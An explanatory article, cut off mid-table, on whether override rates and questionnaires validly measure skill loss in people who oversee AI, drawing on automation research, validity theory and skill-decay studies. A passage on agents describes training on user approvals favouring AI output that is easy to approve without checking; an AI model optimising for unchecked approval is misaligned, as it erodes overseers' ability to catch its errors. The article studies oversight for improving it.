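# Measuring the deskilling of human overseers of AI: are usage and self-report indicators valid?

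## Human overseers of AI and how their skills can decline

An overseer of AI is a person whose job includes checking, correcting or stopping an AI system. For example, a radiologist oversees AI when software marks a suspected bleed on a head scan and she either confirms the mark or writes a different report. A software engineer does so when he reads code written by an AI agent, which is a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, and decides whether the code may go into the product. A benefits official does so when she confirms a computer's risk score before refusing a claim. Overseers are usually experts in the underlying work, because monitoring and intervening require expert judgement, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also describes overseers who train specifically to detect AI failures. The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of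 high-risk systems.

Most overseers learned to judge the work by doing it. Once an AI system does it for them, they practise less, and what they know may fade. Deskilling is this loss of skill or knowledge through disuse. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writing none. She may eventually lose her sense of what a contract has left out.

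### What overseers do

The overseer's work has three parts: noticing an error, diagnosing it and taking over. The radiologist notices an error when she sees that the software's report does not match the image. She diagnoses it by working out what the image shows, and perhaps why the software got it wrong. She takes over by writing the report herself, or by reading the whole day's list by eye when the software is down. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequence of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. It treats detecting errors and taking over from a failed system as separate achievements with separate requirements. A person can be fit for only one of these tasks. The benefits official, for example, may well see that a score is absurd without being able to work out the right one.

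Two rates measure how well an overseer notices errors. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the overseer identifies as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the overseer rejects. Suppose AI software writes reports on 1,000 scans and gets 40 of them wrong. A radiologist who identifies 30 of the wrong reports has a catch rate of 75%. If she also rejects 48 of the 960 correct reports, her false-alarm rate is 5%.

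Either rate alone can mislead. A radiologist who rejected every report would catch every error but would also reject every correct report. If she only became more suspicious, both rates would rise, but she would be no better at telling good reports from bad. The pairing comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Neither rate measures how well an overseer can diagnose a problem or take over.

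### From doing to reviewing

Software development shows how far work can shift to AI. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at its developer, Anthropic, in September 2026, according to the company's share prospectus. Before February 2025, Claude's share of Anthropic's production code was in the low single digits, according to the news site The Decoder. Anthropic's engineers now increasingly direct and review Claude's work. The 90% figure is imprecise because Anthropic did not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code goes into use without human edits. It also measures only who typed the code, and humans may still exercise much of the judgement.

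In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) describe how their team at Anthropic handed most of the reading to machines. Claude reviews each change, and a classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author of the change. Between June and September, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. These are good results for the people and machines together, but they don't show how many of the errors the people would have found by themselves. Since November 2026, Anthropic has offered customers a similar arrangement, in which agents approve routine changes under rules that the customer sets (Help Net Security, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, 2026).

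### Two kinds of knowledge

An engineer can lose two kinds of knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts and concepts that a person can state. An engineer has it if she can explain that a race condition is a fault in which two processes use the same data at once, so that the result depends on which finishes first. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, and a person shows it by doing it. She has it if she can read three hundred lines of payment code and find where two refund requests can both pass the balance check before either reduces the balance.

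People can know about bugs without being good at finding them, and vice versa. For example, a student may define a race condition perfectly but never find one, while an experienced programmer may stop at the faulty line immediately but struggle to explain why.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising a machine can leave a person unfit to supervise it. She focused on the control rooms of process plants, such as chemical works, and included some examples from the flight deck.

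Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires manual control skills, and diagnosing the fault requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. Both weaken without use. An experienced operator brings the plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and leaves the output swinging around its target. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like an inexperienced one. The operator then has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

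Knowledge also declines without use. People recall more quickly what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so they retain little from lessons without practical exercises. This decline is made worse by the fact that operators have to step in when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Monitoring a system does not replace the practice operators lose when they stop running it themselves. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing their values. If the company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator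 cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

For measurement, it matters that the decline can appear late and should be worst where the automation is most reliable. The first people to monitor an automated plant were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors would not have. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice, whereas a plant that almost never fails may need to spend the most on training. Bainbridge recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was not feasible.

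The studies of manual control that Bainbridge cited compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. They did not follow the same people through years of monitoring, so the claim that experienced operators lose their skill this way was an inference. Later work on pilots supports it only in part. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises that work as showing that cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. For overseers of AI, losing these cognitive skills is more worrying than losing manual ones, since nearly all their work depends on them.

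### The same argument for AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make their users passive, just as automatic control made plant operators passive. An agent's user is also its overseer, because the agent keeps stopping to ask for permission. After enough of these requests, people approve without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, whereas in Bainbridge's control room too little happened to hold a person's attention. In both cases, people look for less evidence and consider fewer alternatives. The skills needed for checking go unused, and beginners may never develop them.

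The 2026 argument includes a feedback loop that Bainbridge does not describe. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve their output. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers count these approvals as successes, training will favour output that is easy to approve without careful checking, and overseers will then check even less carefully.

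Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a result for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This is a fair reply about how difficult oversight is, but it gives less support to the claim that anyone's skill has declined.

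On that point, the position paper relies on other people's studies, many of which measured over-reliance or collected developers' complaints about their own attention. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the field evidence for real loss consists of one contested observational study, the pilots, and some small or correlational findings. In the observational study, endoscopists working without AI found fewer growths after AI was introduced than before. AI researchers have added little to this evidence. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

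Mitchell and colleagues' slogan, "oversight degrades the overseer", is also too broad. They use "degrades" for fatigue, misplaced trust, lost awareness and lost skill, although a night's sleep can cure fatigue but won't restore a lost skill.

### One missed error, five explanations

Suppose an agent's change to a refund service contains the race condition described above. An engineer reviews and approves the change, and the service refunds some customers twice. Nobody can tell just from the engineer missing the bug what went wrong with the review.

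An engineer who misses a faulty line in code she is reviewing may have lost the skill to spot it. Suppose she wrote this kind of code every week five years ago and would have noticed the fault then, but has since mostly approved other kinds of code. This is deskilling, and the remedy is to restore her practice, for instance by having her regularly write and debug such code without AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, because people do worse on assessments that they used to pass. But this decline is visible only if someone still assesses the skill, and an engineer who always works with AI may show no decline.

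Alternatively, she may never have had the skill. If she joined the company after agents had taken over the coding, she may never have found a race condition by herself. This is called never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which she would have learned it. Refresher practice won't be enough because she has no earlier skill to restore. She needs to be taught from the start and to attempt problems herself before she sees the AI's answer. Senior staff can also lack skills they never learned. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, points out that an experienced clinician is again a novice when faced with an unfamiliar kind of case, and much the same is true of an experienced engineer working in a new programming language. Greengrass adds that one test without AI may not distinguish lost skill from never-skilling, since people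 in both groups fail it. Those who once had the knowledge should relearn it faster afterwards, but this prediction rests on general memory research and still needs testing in clinicians.

A third possibility is that she has the skill but deferred to the AI. An automated reviewer had already reported no problems, so she either didn't look for any or dismissed a doubt she had. This is automation bias: accepting a machine's advice, or missing problems it missed, without adequate checking. Skilled people are prone to it. The World Economic Forum's article mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had an error rate of about 55% even though the information they needed was in front of them. More coding practice would do little to fix this, but it might help to have her record her own judgement before she sees the AI's.

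She may also have lost track of the current situation. She knew what a race condition was and looked for one, but she did not know that another agent had removed a safeguard elsewhere in the program that morning. The change she was checking would have been harmless with the safeguard in place. Bainbridge called this short-lived knowledge "working storage" and noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Current writers call it "situation awareness". It is hard to maintain in large AI-written programs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, nobody has a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase. A briefing on recent changes and time to take it in would have helped her.

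Last, she may not have tried very hard. Sixty changes were waiting and she spent forty seconds on this one. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports, from a survey it does not name, that half of developers do not check AI-generated code because it takes longer than checking a colleague's. Gaube and colleagues note that employers can cause this with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The evidence review in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) links uncritical acceptance to low individual accountability. It also describes a survey in which knowledge workers who trusted generative AI more reported less effort on several kinds of thinking, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that those workers had become less able. In this case, the remedy is a shorter queue, more time per change and clear responsibility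 for what the engineer approves.

Reduced effort and automation bias are hard to tell apart, since trusting the machine is a common reason for not trying. Lost skill is easier to distinguish from both. The engineer can be tested on a comparable change with no verdict from the AI, a full briefing and an unhurried hour. If she finds the fault, she still has the skill, and her employer should look at her working conditions. If she doesn't, the likely explanations are deskilling and never-skilling, and her record from before the agents arrived may show which.

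More than one explanation can hold at once, and one can turn into another over time. *AI as Teammate* describes how each decision to hand a task to the AI may be sensible on its own, while together these decisions erode the skill. An engineer who skims for two years because the queue is long may find, once it shortens, that they no longer catch the faults they used to, even when they read carefully.

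## What makes an indicator of skill loss valid

Testing every engineer in this way takes time. It is quicker to use quantities that an organisation already records, such as the override rate (the share of AI outputs that an overseer rejects or changes), or to hand out a questionnaire about dependence on AI. An indicator is an easily recorded quantity used as a sign of skill. Researchers judge it against a criterion, which is a direct measure of skill.

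Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have argued about it for a century, mostly over tests of intelligence, personality and school achievement. According to the *Standards* published jointly by three American testing and psychology associations, validity depends on a score's proposed use as well as its meaning. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, calls this a consensus definition, but some prominent theorists reject it, and their disagreement affects what we can conclude from an override rate.

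### Constructs and criteria

The simplest way to validate an indicator is to correlate it with a criterion. A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together across a group, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out that the criterion may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychologist uses a psychiatrist's ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid. But the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid partly for straightening a desk blotter, which is no better evidence than counting dots. A manager's opinion of how well an engineer reviews code has the same weakness if the manager has watched only a few reviews.

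Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a test without an adequate criterion be validated as a measure of a construct, an attribute that researchers assume people have and expect to see reflected in their performance. Skill at overseeing AI is a construct that includes noticing errors, diagnosing them and taking over, and no single test covers all of it.

Researchers validate a measure of a construct by predicting what its scores should and should not correlate with, and then checking. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but not with the students' career aims, anxiety is the better explanation.

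A good measure can eventually replace the criterion first used to validate it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with the sense of touch. They now trust thermometers over touch because the readings are more consistent and fit a theory of heat. An indicator of oversight skill could likewise come to replace direct tests, but it would first have to agree with them.

### Validity as an argument, or as a cause

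Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), applied these principles to any summary of how people behave, which would include an override rate. He described two main threats to validity. First, a score may leave out part of the construct. An override rate, for example, does not measure whether the overseer could take over from a failed system. Second, a score may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Poor readers may get low marks on a test of subject knowledge because the questions are hard to read. Irrelevant influences can also raise scores. If the AI system flags its own doubtful outputs, a reviewer who rejects only those will look more skilled than he is.

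Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treated validation as checking the argument that leads from a score to a decision. Suppose a college uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires certain algebra skills, that the test measures those skills, and that the pass mark is set correctly. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course teaches what the weaker students lack. Kane recommended concentrating on the most doubtful assumptions, because researchers otherwise tend to collect whatever evidence is most convenient.

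An employer who sends reviewers on a refresher course when their override rates fall assumes that a lower rate means more missed errors, that the reviewers miss them because they have lost skill, and that the course restores it. The assumption about lost skill looks especially doubtful, since haste or misplaced trust in the AI would also make reviewers miss errors.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that evidence for what a score means does not by itself justify using the score for a given purpose. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, goes further and argues that meaning and use are separate concerns that the word "validity" has confused. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), in *The argument-based approach to validity*, apply that approach to health measures and hold that validity belongs to an interpretation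 of a measure's scores in a particular context, not to the measure itself. If so, evidence about radiologists' override rates would not automatically carry over to software engineers.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, correlations with other measures are not enough to establish validity.

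In a hypothetical hospital, radiologists who override the AI more often are also better at reading scans without it, but only because the hospital sends its best radiologists the hardest scans, on which the AI makes the most mistakes. Anyone who read those scans would override more often. For Borsboom and colleagues, the override rate does not measure skill here, however high the correlation. Under Cronbach and Meehl's approach, the correlation is one piece of evidence, and researchers would look for rival explanations. Comparing the radiologists on identical scans would reveal this one. Under Kane's approach, validity depends on what the rate is used to claim. It might help the hospital guess who its stronger radiologists are as long as it assigns scans this way, but it could not justify retraining anyone.

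The causal definition is also lenient about how strongly skill must affect an indicator. Suppose skill affects the override rate slightly, while the AI's accuracy affects it enormously. The rate meets Borsboom's condition because skill causes some of its variation. But Messick's objection about irrelevant influences still applies, and the rate would be nearly useless for detecting deskilling. An employer needs an indicator that responds to skill and little else.

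### Five questions for every indicator

These theories, together with the purpose of catching a decline in time, lead to five questions:

1. Does the indicator correlate with a direct test of skill?
2. Does it stay still when only the AI, the workload or the incentives change?
3. Does it register change within a person, as well as differences between people?
4. Is it reliable enough to show a change?
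5. Does it move before harm occurs?

### How much a modest correlation is worth

Suppose an indicator correlates at 0.3 with a direct test of skill, scores on both are normally distributed, and an employer investigates the fifth of overseers with the worst indicator scores. About 6.6% of all overseers would be in the worst fifth on both measures. Since the employer investigates 20% of overseers, only about a third of those investigated (6.6/20) would be in the worst fifth for skill, compared with 20% if they were picked at random.

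Among 1,000 overseers, the employer would investigate 200, find about 66 of the 200 least skilled, and miss the other 134. About 66 of those investigated would have above-average skill. Even with a correlation of 0.6, only about half the picks would be correct. An indicator like this can help an employer decide where to begin testing but is a poor basis for judging any one person. It also does not measure loss, since somebody in the worst fifth may never have had the skill.

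### Changes that have nothing to do with skill

Employers can easily check whether an indicator is measuring skill by comparing the days just before and just after a new version of the AI system is installed. If a company installs it over a weekend, the reviewers are as skilled on Monday as they were on Friday, so an indicator that jumps on Monday is responding to the AI. Employers can run the same check when the queue of work doubles or a bonus scheme starts.

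Researchers who study reliance on AI face a related problem. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that agreement with an AI does not show whether people relied on it or reached the same answer independently. Some experimenters therefore record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice. They can then calculate the "switch fraction", how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's, or the "weight of advice", how far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's.

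Both measures describe reliance rather than skill. A weak reviewer who sensibly adopts good advice will have a high switch fraction, and so will a strong reviewer who has stopped trusting her own judgement. The switch fraction also requires a single correct answer. As Ibrahim and colleagues explain, people often work with language models through a long exchange, accepting some parts of an output and rejecting others, so there may be no clear first answer to record.

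Incentives can shift questionnaire scores as well. Cronbach and Meehl cited experiments that compared people's scores when they were told to answer truthfully with their scores when they were told to look good to an employer. If the two scores differ widely, they cannot be a good guide to what the person is normally like. An overseer who fills in a dependence questionnaire for her manager may try to look good without being told to.

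### From differences between people to one person's decline

A correlation across people describes who scores higher than whom. It does not show what happens to one person's indicator as that person's skill falls. These invented figures for three engineers show how far the two can diverge:

| Engineer | Override rate, January | Override rate, December | Unaided test score, January | Unaided test score, December |
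|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4% | 6% | 50 | 44 |
| Ben | 8% | 10% | 65 | 59 |
| Carla | 12% | 14% | 80 | 74 |

In both January and December, the correlation between override rate and test score across the three engineers is 1. When the six pairs of figures are pooled, it is still 0.86. Yet between the two months, each engineer's override rate rose by two points while their test score fell by six. A manager who learned from the January figures that a high override rate goes with high skill would wrongly conclude from the December rates that all three had improved.

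This pattern could easily arise. People who know the code well find more faults in it, which produces the differences between Anna, Ben and Carla. But as each of them becomes less familiar with the code, they may start to reject whatever they don't understand.

In real data too, a relation found across people may not hold within each individual. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a review of research approaches in psychology, describes an analysis of six samples by Fisher and colleagues. Fear and avoidance always went together across people, but the relation varied much more within individuals, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid of it. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* reports that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but when researchers followed 30 people individually, the link between mood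 and cortisol differed greatly from person to person.

Group results carry over to individuals only under a condition called ergodicity. Roughly, each person's pattern over time must match the pattern across people at one moment, and the averages must not drift. Deskilling is a drift, so researchers cannot assume ergodicity when measuring it. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make the same point about their causal account in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Even if differences in skill between people cause differences in their scores, a change in one person's skill would not necessarily change that person's score. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* recommends testing how often results from individuals generalise to others, rather than assuming that a group trend describes each member.

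The direct way to test whether an indicator tracks skill is to change someone's skill and see whether the indicator changes too. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychologist Porteus, who found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning ability. Researchers could follow the same overseers through a long period without practice, or through a training course, and check whether the indicator changes with their scores on a direct test of skill.

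### Noise in measures of change

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than noise, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. A test can be reliable on each occasion and still measure change badly, because subtracting one score from another removes whatever has stayed the same about a person and combines the noise from both occasions.

A skills test with a reliability of 0.8 can produce change scores with a reliability of only one third. Suppose an employer gives the test to the same overseers twice, a year apart, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7. If the scores have a variance of 1 each time, the change in scores has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.6. Measurement error contributes 0.2 each time, or 0.4 in total if the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. The remaining 0.2 is real change, which is one third of the 0.6.

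If the standard deviation of the test is 10 points, noise alone will move about one person in twenty by more than 12 points in either direction. The six-point falls in the table would therefore be indistinguishable from noise for Anna, Ben or Carla individually. But for a department of 100 engineers, the standard error of the average change would be less than a point, so an average fall of six points would be far too large to be noise. An employer may therefore learn that its reviewers are getting worse long before it can tell which ones. Longer tests and more frequent testing would help it identify them sooner.

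Even if an experiment shows that a group lost skill after using AI, the test it used may be a poor way to identify which members lost the most. *The reliability paradox* explains that experiments produce robust group effects most easily when people differ little from one another, whereas ranking individuals requires that they differ a lot.

### Warning before harm

An indicator can track skill accurately and still change too late for anyone to act. More customers will receive double refunds once reviewers stop catching race conditions, but by then the company has already paid. A leading indicator changes early enough. If retraining takes three months, a warning one month before reviewers become unsafe leaves two months in which the employer needs another safeguard.

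Hours of unaided practice may be the best early warning of skill loss. When an engineer stops writing code without AI, her practice hours fall before her skill does, because the lack of practice causes the loss. On Borsboom's definition, practice hours do not measure skill, because changes in skill would have to cause changes in the hours. They could still support a prediction that skill will fall. Unlike a claim that skill has already fallen, this prediction requires evidence of how much practice people can miss before they decline.

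### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in banking tended to break down when policymakers relied on them for control. A measure may track skill while nobody has a reason to influence it. Once a reward depends on the number, people look for the easiest way to produce it, which may require no skill.

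Suppose an employer worries that reviewers are approving everything and requires them to reject 10% of the AI's changes. Out of 1,000 changes, 40 are wrong. A skilled reviewer who catches 36 errors and also rejects 64 correct changes meets the quota. A reviewer who rejects every tenth change without reading it also meets the quota, but on average catches 4 errors and rejects 96 correct changes. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the skilled reviewer's catch rate is 90% and the other's is 10%. A perfect reviewer, who rejected only the 40 wrong changes, would miss the quota. If requests for small edits count as overrides, a reviewer could also reach 10% by asking the AI to rename variables.

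Direct tests of skill are open to the same pressure, because people can prepare for them. If coaching raises a pupil's test score, this counts against the test as a measure of ability only if their schoolwork doesn't improve too. Cronbach and Meehl took this distinction from Harold Gulliksen. An engineer who prepares for a review test by hunting for faults in unfamiliar code will become a better reviewer, whereas one who memorises the dozen faults from last year's test will not. An employer can tell the two apart only by testing them on faults that neither has seen.

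## Testing declarative and procedural knowledge

A direct test of an overseer's skill has to measure both what she can explain (declarative knowledge) and what she can do (procedural knowledge). Examiners test declarative knowledge with questions. In a recall question, a radiologist describes in her own words how a fresh bleed looks on a CT scan. In a recognition question, she picks the right description from four. Recognition is easier, and Ritter, Baxter and colleagues (2010) note in *Learning and Retention* that people can recognise a correct item before they can produce one. Overseers have to identify faults without a list of options, so recall questions are usually closer to the job.

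To test procedural knowledge, the examiner sets a task and scores how well the person does it. For example, a radiologist reads scans under a time limit, an engineer debugs a program, or a pilot flies a simulator with the autopilot off. Asking people to describe how they do these things is a poor substitute, because skilled performance is partly automatic. People who ride a bicycle well can't put into words the knowledge they use.

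Suppose two radiologists take both kinds of test. The first gets 19 out of 20 on the written test. She knows that fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan and that it can collect in a thin layer under the skull. But when she reads 50 scans, she finds only 6 of the 10 bleeds, because she tends not to look closely along the edge of the bone. The second radiologist finds 9 of the 10 but gets only 11 on the written test. She has forgotten, for example, that blood darkens as it ages, so she could miss a two-week-old bleed that looks much like the brain tissue next to it. A hospital that used only the written test would retrain the second radiologist first, even though the first missed more bleeds. Using only those 50 scans would not reveal the gap in the second radiologist's knowledge.

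### Which kind of knowledge fades faster

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising it and were later tested again. Scores fell by an average of 0.95 standard deviations. The loss was 1.15 for cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 for physical tasks, which require strength or coordination. If scores are normally distributed, the average score fell to about the 13th percentile of end-of-training scores for cognitive tasks and about the 23rd for physical tasks.

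Some of this gap may come from how researchers scored the tasks. Losses averaged 1.00 when they measured accuracy and 0.32 when they measured speed. They measured accuracy in 95 of the 109 results for cognitive tasks but only 50 of the 69 for physical ones. The losses also did not grow steadily with time. They averaged 1.01 after one to seven days without practice, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.27 after more than a year, though the last average is based on only three results. Different studies tested different tasks at each interval, so these figures don't show how any one skill fades.

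Nearly nine in ten of the original results came from laboratories, and the review did not focus on perceptual skills such as telling kinds of images apart. The review is therefore a weak guide to how quickly radiologists lose the ability to read scans. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research relevant to workplace training, found a much smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

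*An Integrated Theory For Improved Skill Acquisition And Retention* (Kim, Ritter and Koubek, 2013) links forgetting to three stages of learning, which suggests why some knowledge should last longer than other knowledge. At first, a learner relies on facts and instructions and works through the task slowly. With practice, she turns these into procedures, though she still has to remember some steps. Eventually she performs the task largely automatically. Ritter and colleagues had set out an earlier version of the theory in detail.

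In this account, declarative knowledge weakens without use, while procedural knowledge is "basically immune to decay". Someone who stops at the first stage may become unable to do the task at all. Someone at the second stage forgets facts the procedure depends on and so skips steps. At the third stage, someone can still do the task after a long break, as long as it requires no new facts. Kim and colleagues recommend spacing out training sessions so that more of the skill becomes procedural.

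The 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues divided tasks into cognitive and physical, whereas the theory of Kim and colleagues divides knowledge into declarative and procedural. Debugging is a cognitive task, but an experienced engineer does much of it procedurally. The finding that people lose skill at cognitive tasks faster therefore does not show that they lose declarative knowledge faster.

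The evidence also conflicts with the claim that procedural knowledge hardly fades. Performance on physical tasks declined substantially in the 1998 analysis. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results on procedural skills that involve movement. It estimated that people who stop practising lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

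Kim and colleagues could reply that many of these learners never reached the third stage. Many experiments in this field end training at the first error-free attempt, when people probably still depend on remembered steps. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can attribute any decline to leftover declarative knowledge unless researchers separately measure how automatic the skill had become.

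Even if the theory is right, an overseer could handle routine faults well for years while losing the facts she would need for an unusual one. Ritter and colleagues point out that in emergencies and unfamiliar situations, experts go back to reasoning from what they know about the system.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Most retention experiments study people who stop doing a task. Overseers continue to watch a machine do it, which might preserve some of their knowledge. Casner, Geven and colleagues examined this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), which tested 16 working airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each spent about five hours on the experiment and flew a simulator with a copilot who carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

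To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with the autopilot on, by hand with a flight director (which shows the pilot what control movements to make), and by hand without one. Pilots missed an assignment if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. While arriving at the airport, they missed 8% of their speed assignments with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it. They missed 2%, 10% and 10% of their altitude assignments respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the pilots almost never went off course.

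The only significant difference was in speed errors when pilots broke off a landing and climbed away. They made these errors in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and 2 of 32 without it. Lost hand-flying skill probably doesn't explain this, since the pilots did better with less help. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact, although other studies link recent practice to manual flying performance.

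The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point on the route in turn. They had to use radio beacons instead, which none had recently practised. They still knew how to operate the equipment. Of the 16 pilots, 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it. But 7 misjudged where to break off the landing, 6 then flew the wrong heading, and 3 descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Four pilots read an assigned altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. A written question about the altitude would not have revealed that problem. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

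The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that would have warned the pilots:

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Diagnosed it | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

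The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures. Measuring only whether they noticed would have made their skills look excellent. In the airspeed failure, half of the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the aircraft's nose, but only 5 also increased thrust.

These results do not show how much skill any pilot had lost, because the researchers had no earlier test scores. They asked pilots about their past training. All 16 remembered considerable practice with radio beacons, and 13 with puzzling instrument readings. But a pilot can practice a task a lot without ever becoming good at it. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown less automated aircraft. The navigation and failure tasks may have been harder than the hand-flying tasks, which would produce the same pattern even if no pilot's skills had declined.

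An older experiment makes it more believable that pilots really do lose skills. As Casner and colleagues describe it, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. Hand-eye skills held up well, while cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. This experiment had the baseline that the 2014 study lacked, but its pilots had stopped flying completely, so it can't show how years of supervising an autopilot affect skills.

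Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight closely when the computer was navigating, which weakened their skills. The pilots may equally have been less attentive that day, which would cause errors without any loss of skill.

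### Developers learning with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned access to AI, whereas Casner and colleagues could not randomly assign years of cockpit automation. The participants were 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, while the other half had only web search and the instructions.

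Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Conceptual questions tested whether people understood the principles behind the library, code-reading questions tested whether they could tell what a piece of code does, and debugging questions asked them to find and diagnose errors. The conceptual questions test mostly declarative knowledge, and the debugging questions come closest to testing procedural skill. The researchers left out code writing because they did not want to penalise syntax errors, which a developer can easily fix with a search.

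The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the gap is large, at about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code reading, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

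They think the group without AI learned more because its members had to fix their own mistakes. The median developer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. People learned about Trio directly from some of these errors, such as forgetting to tell the program to wait for a result.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

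| Way of using the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
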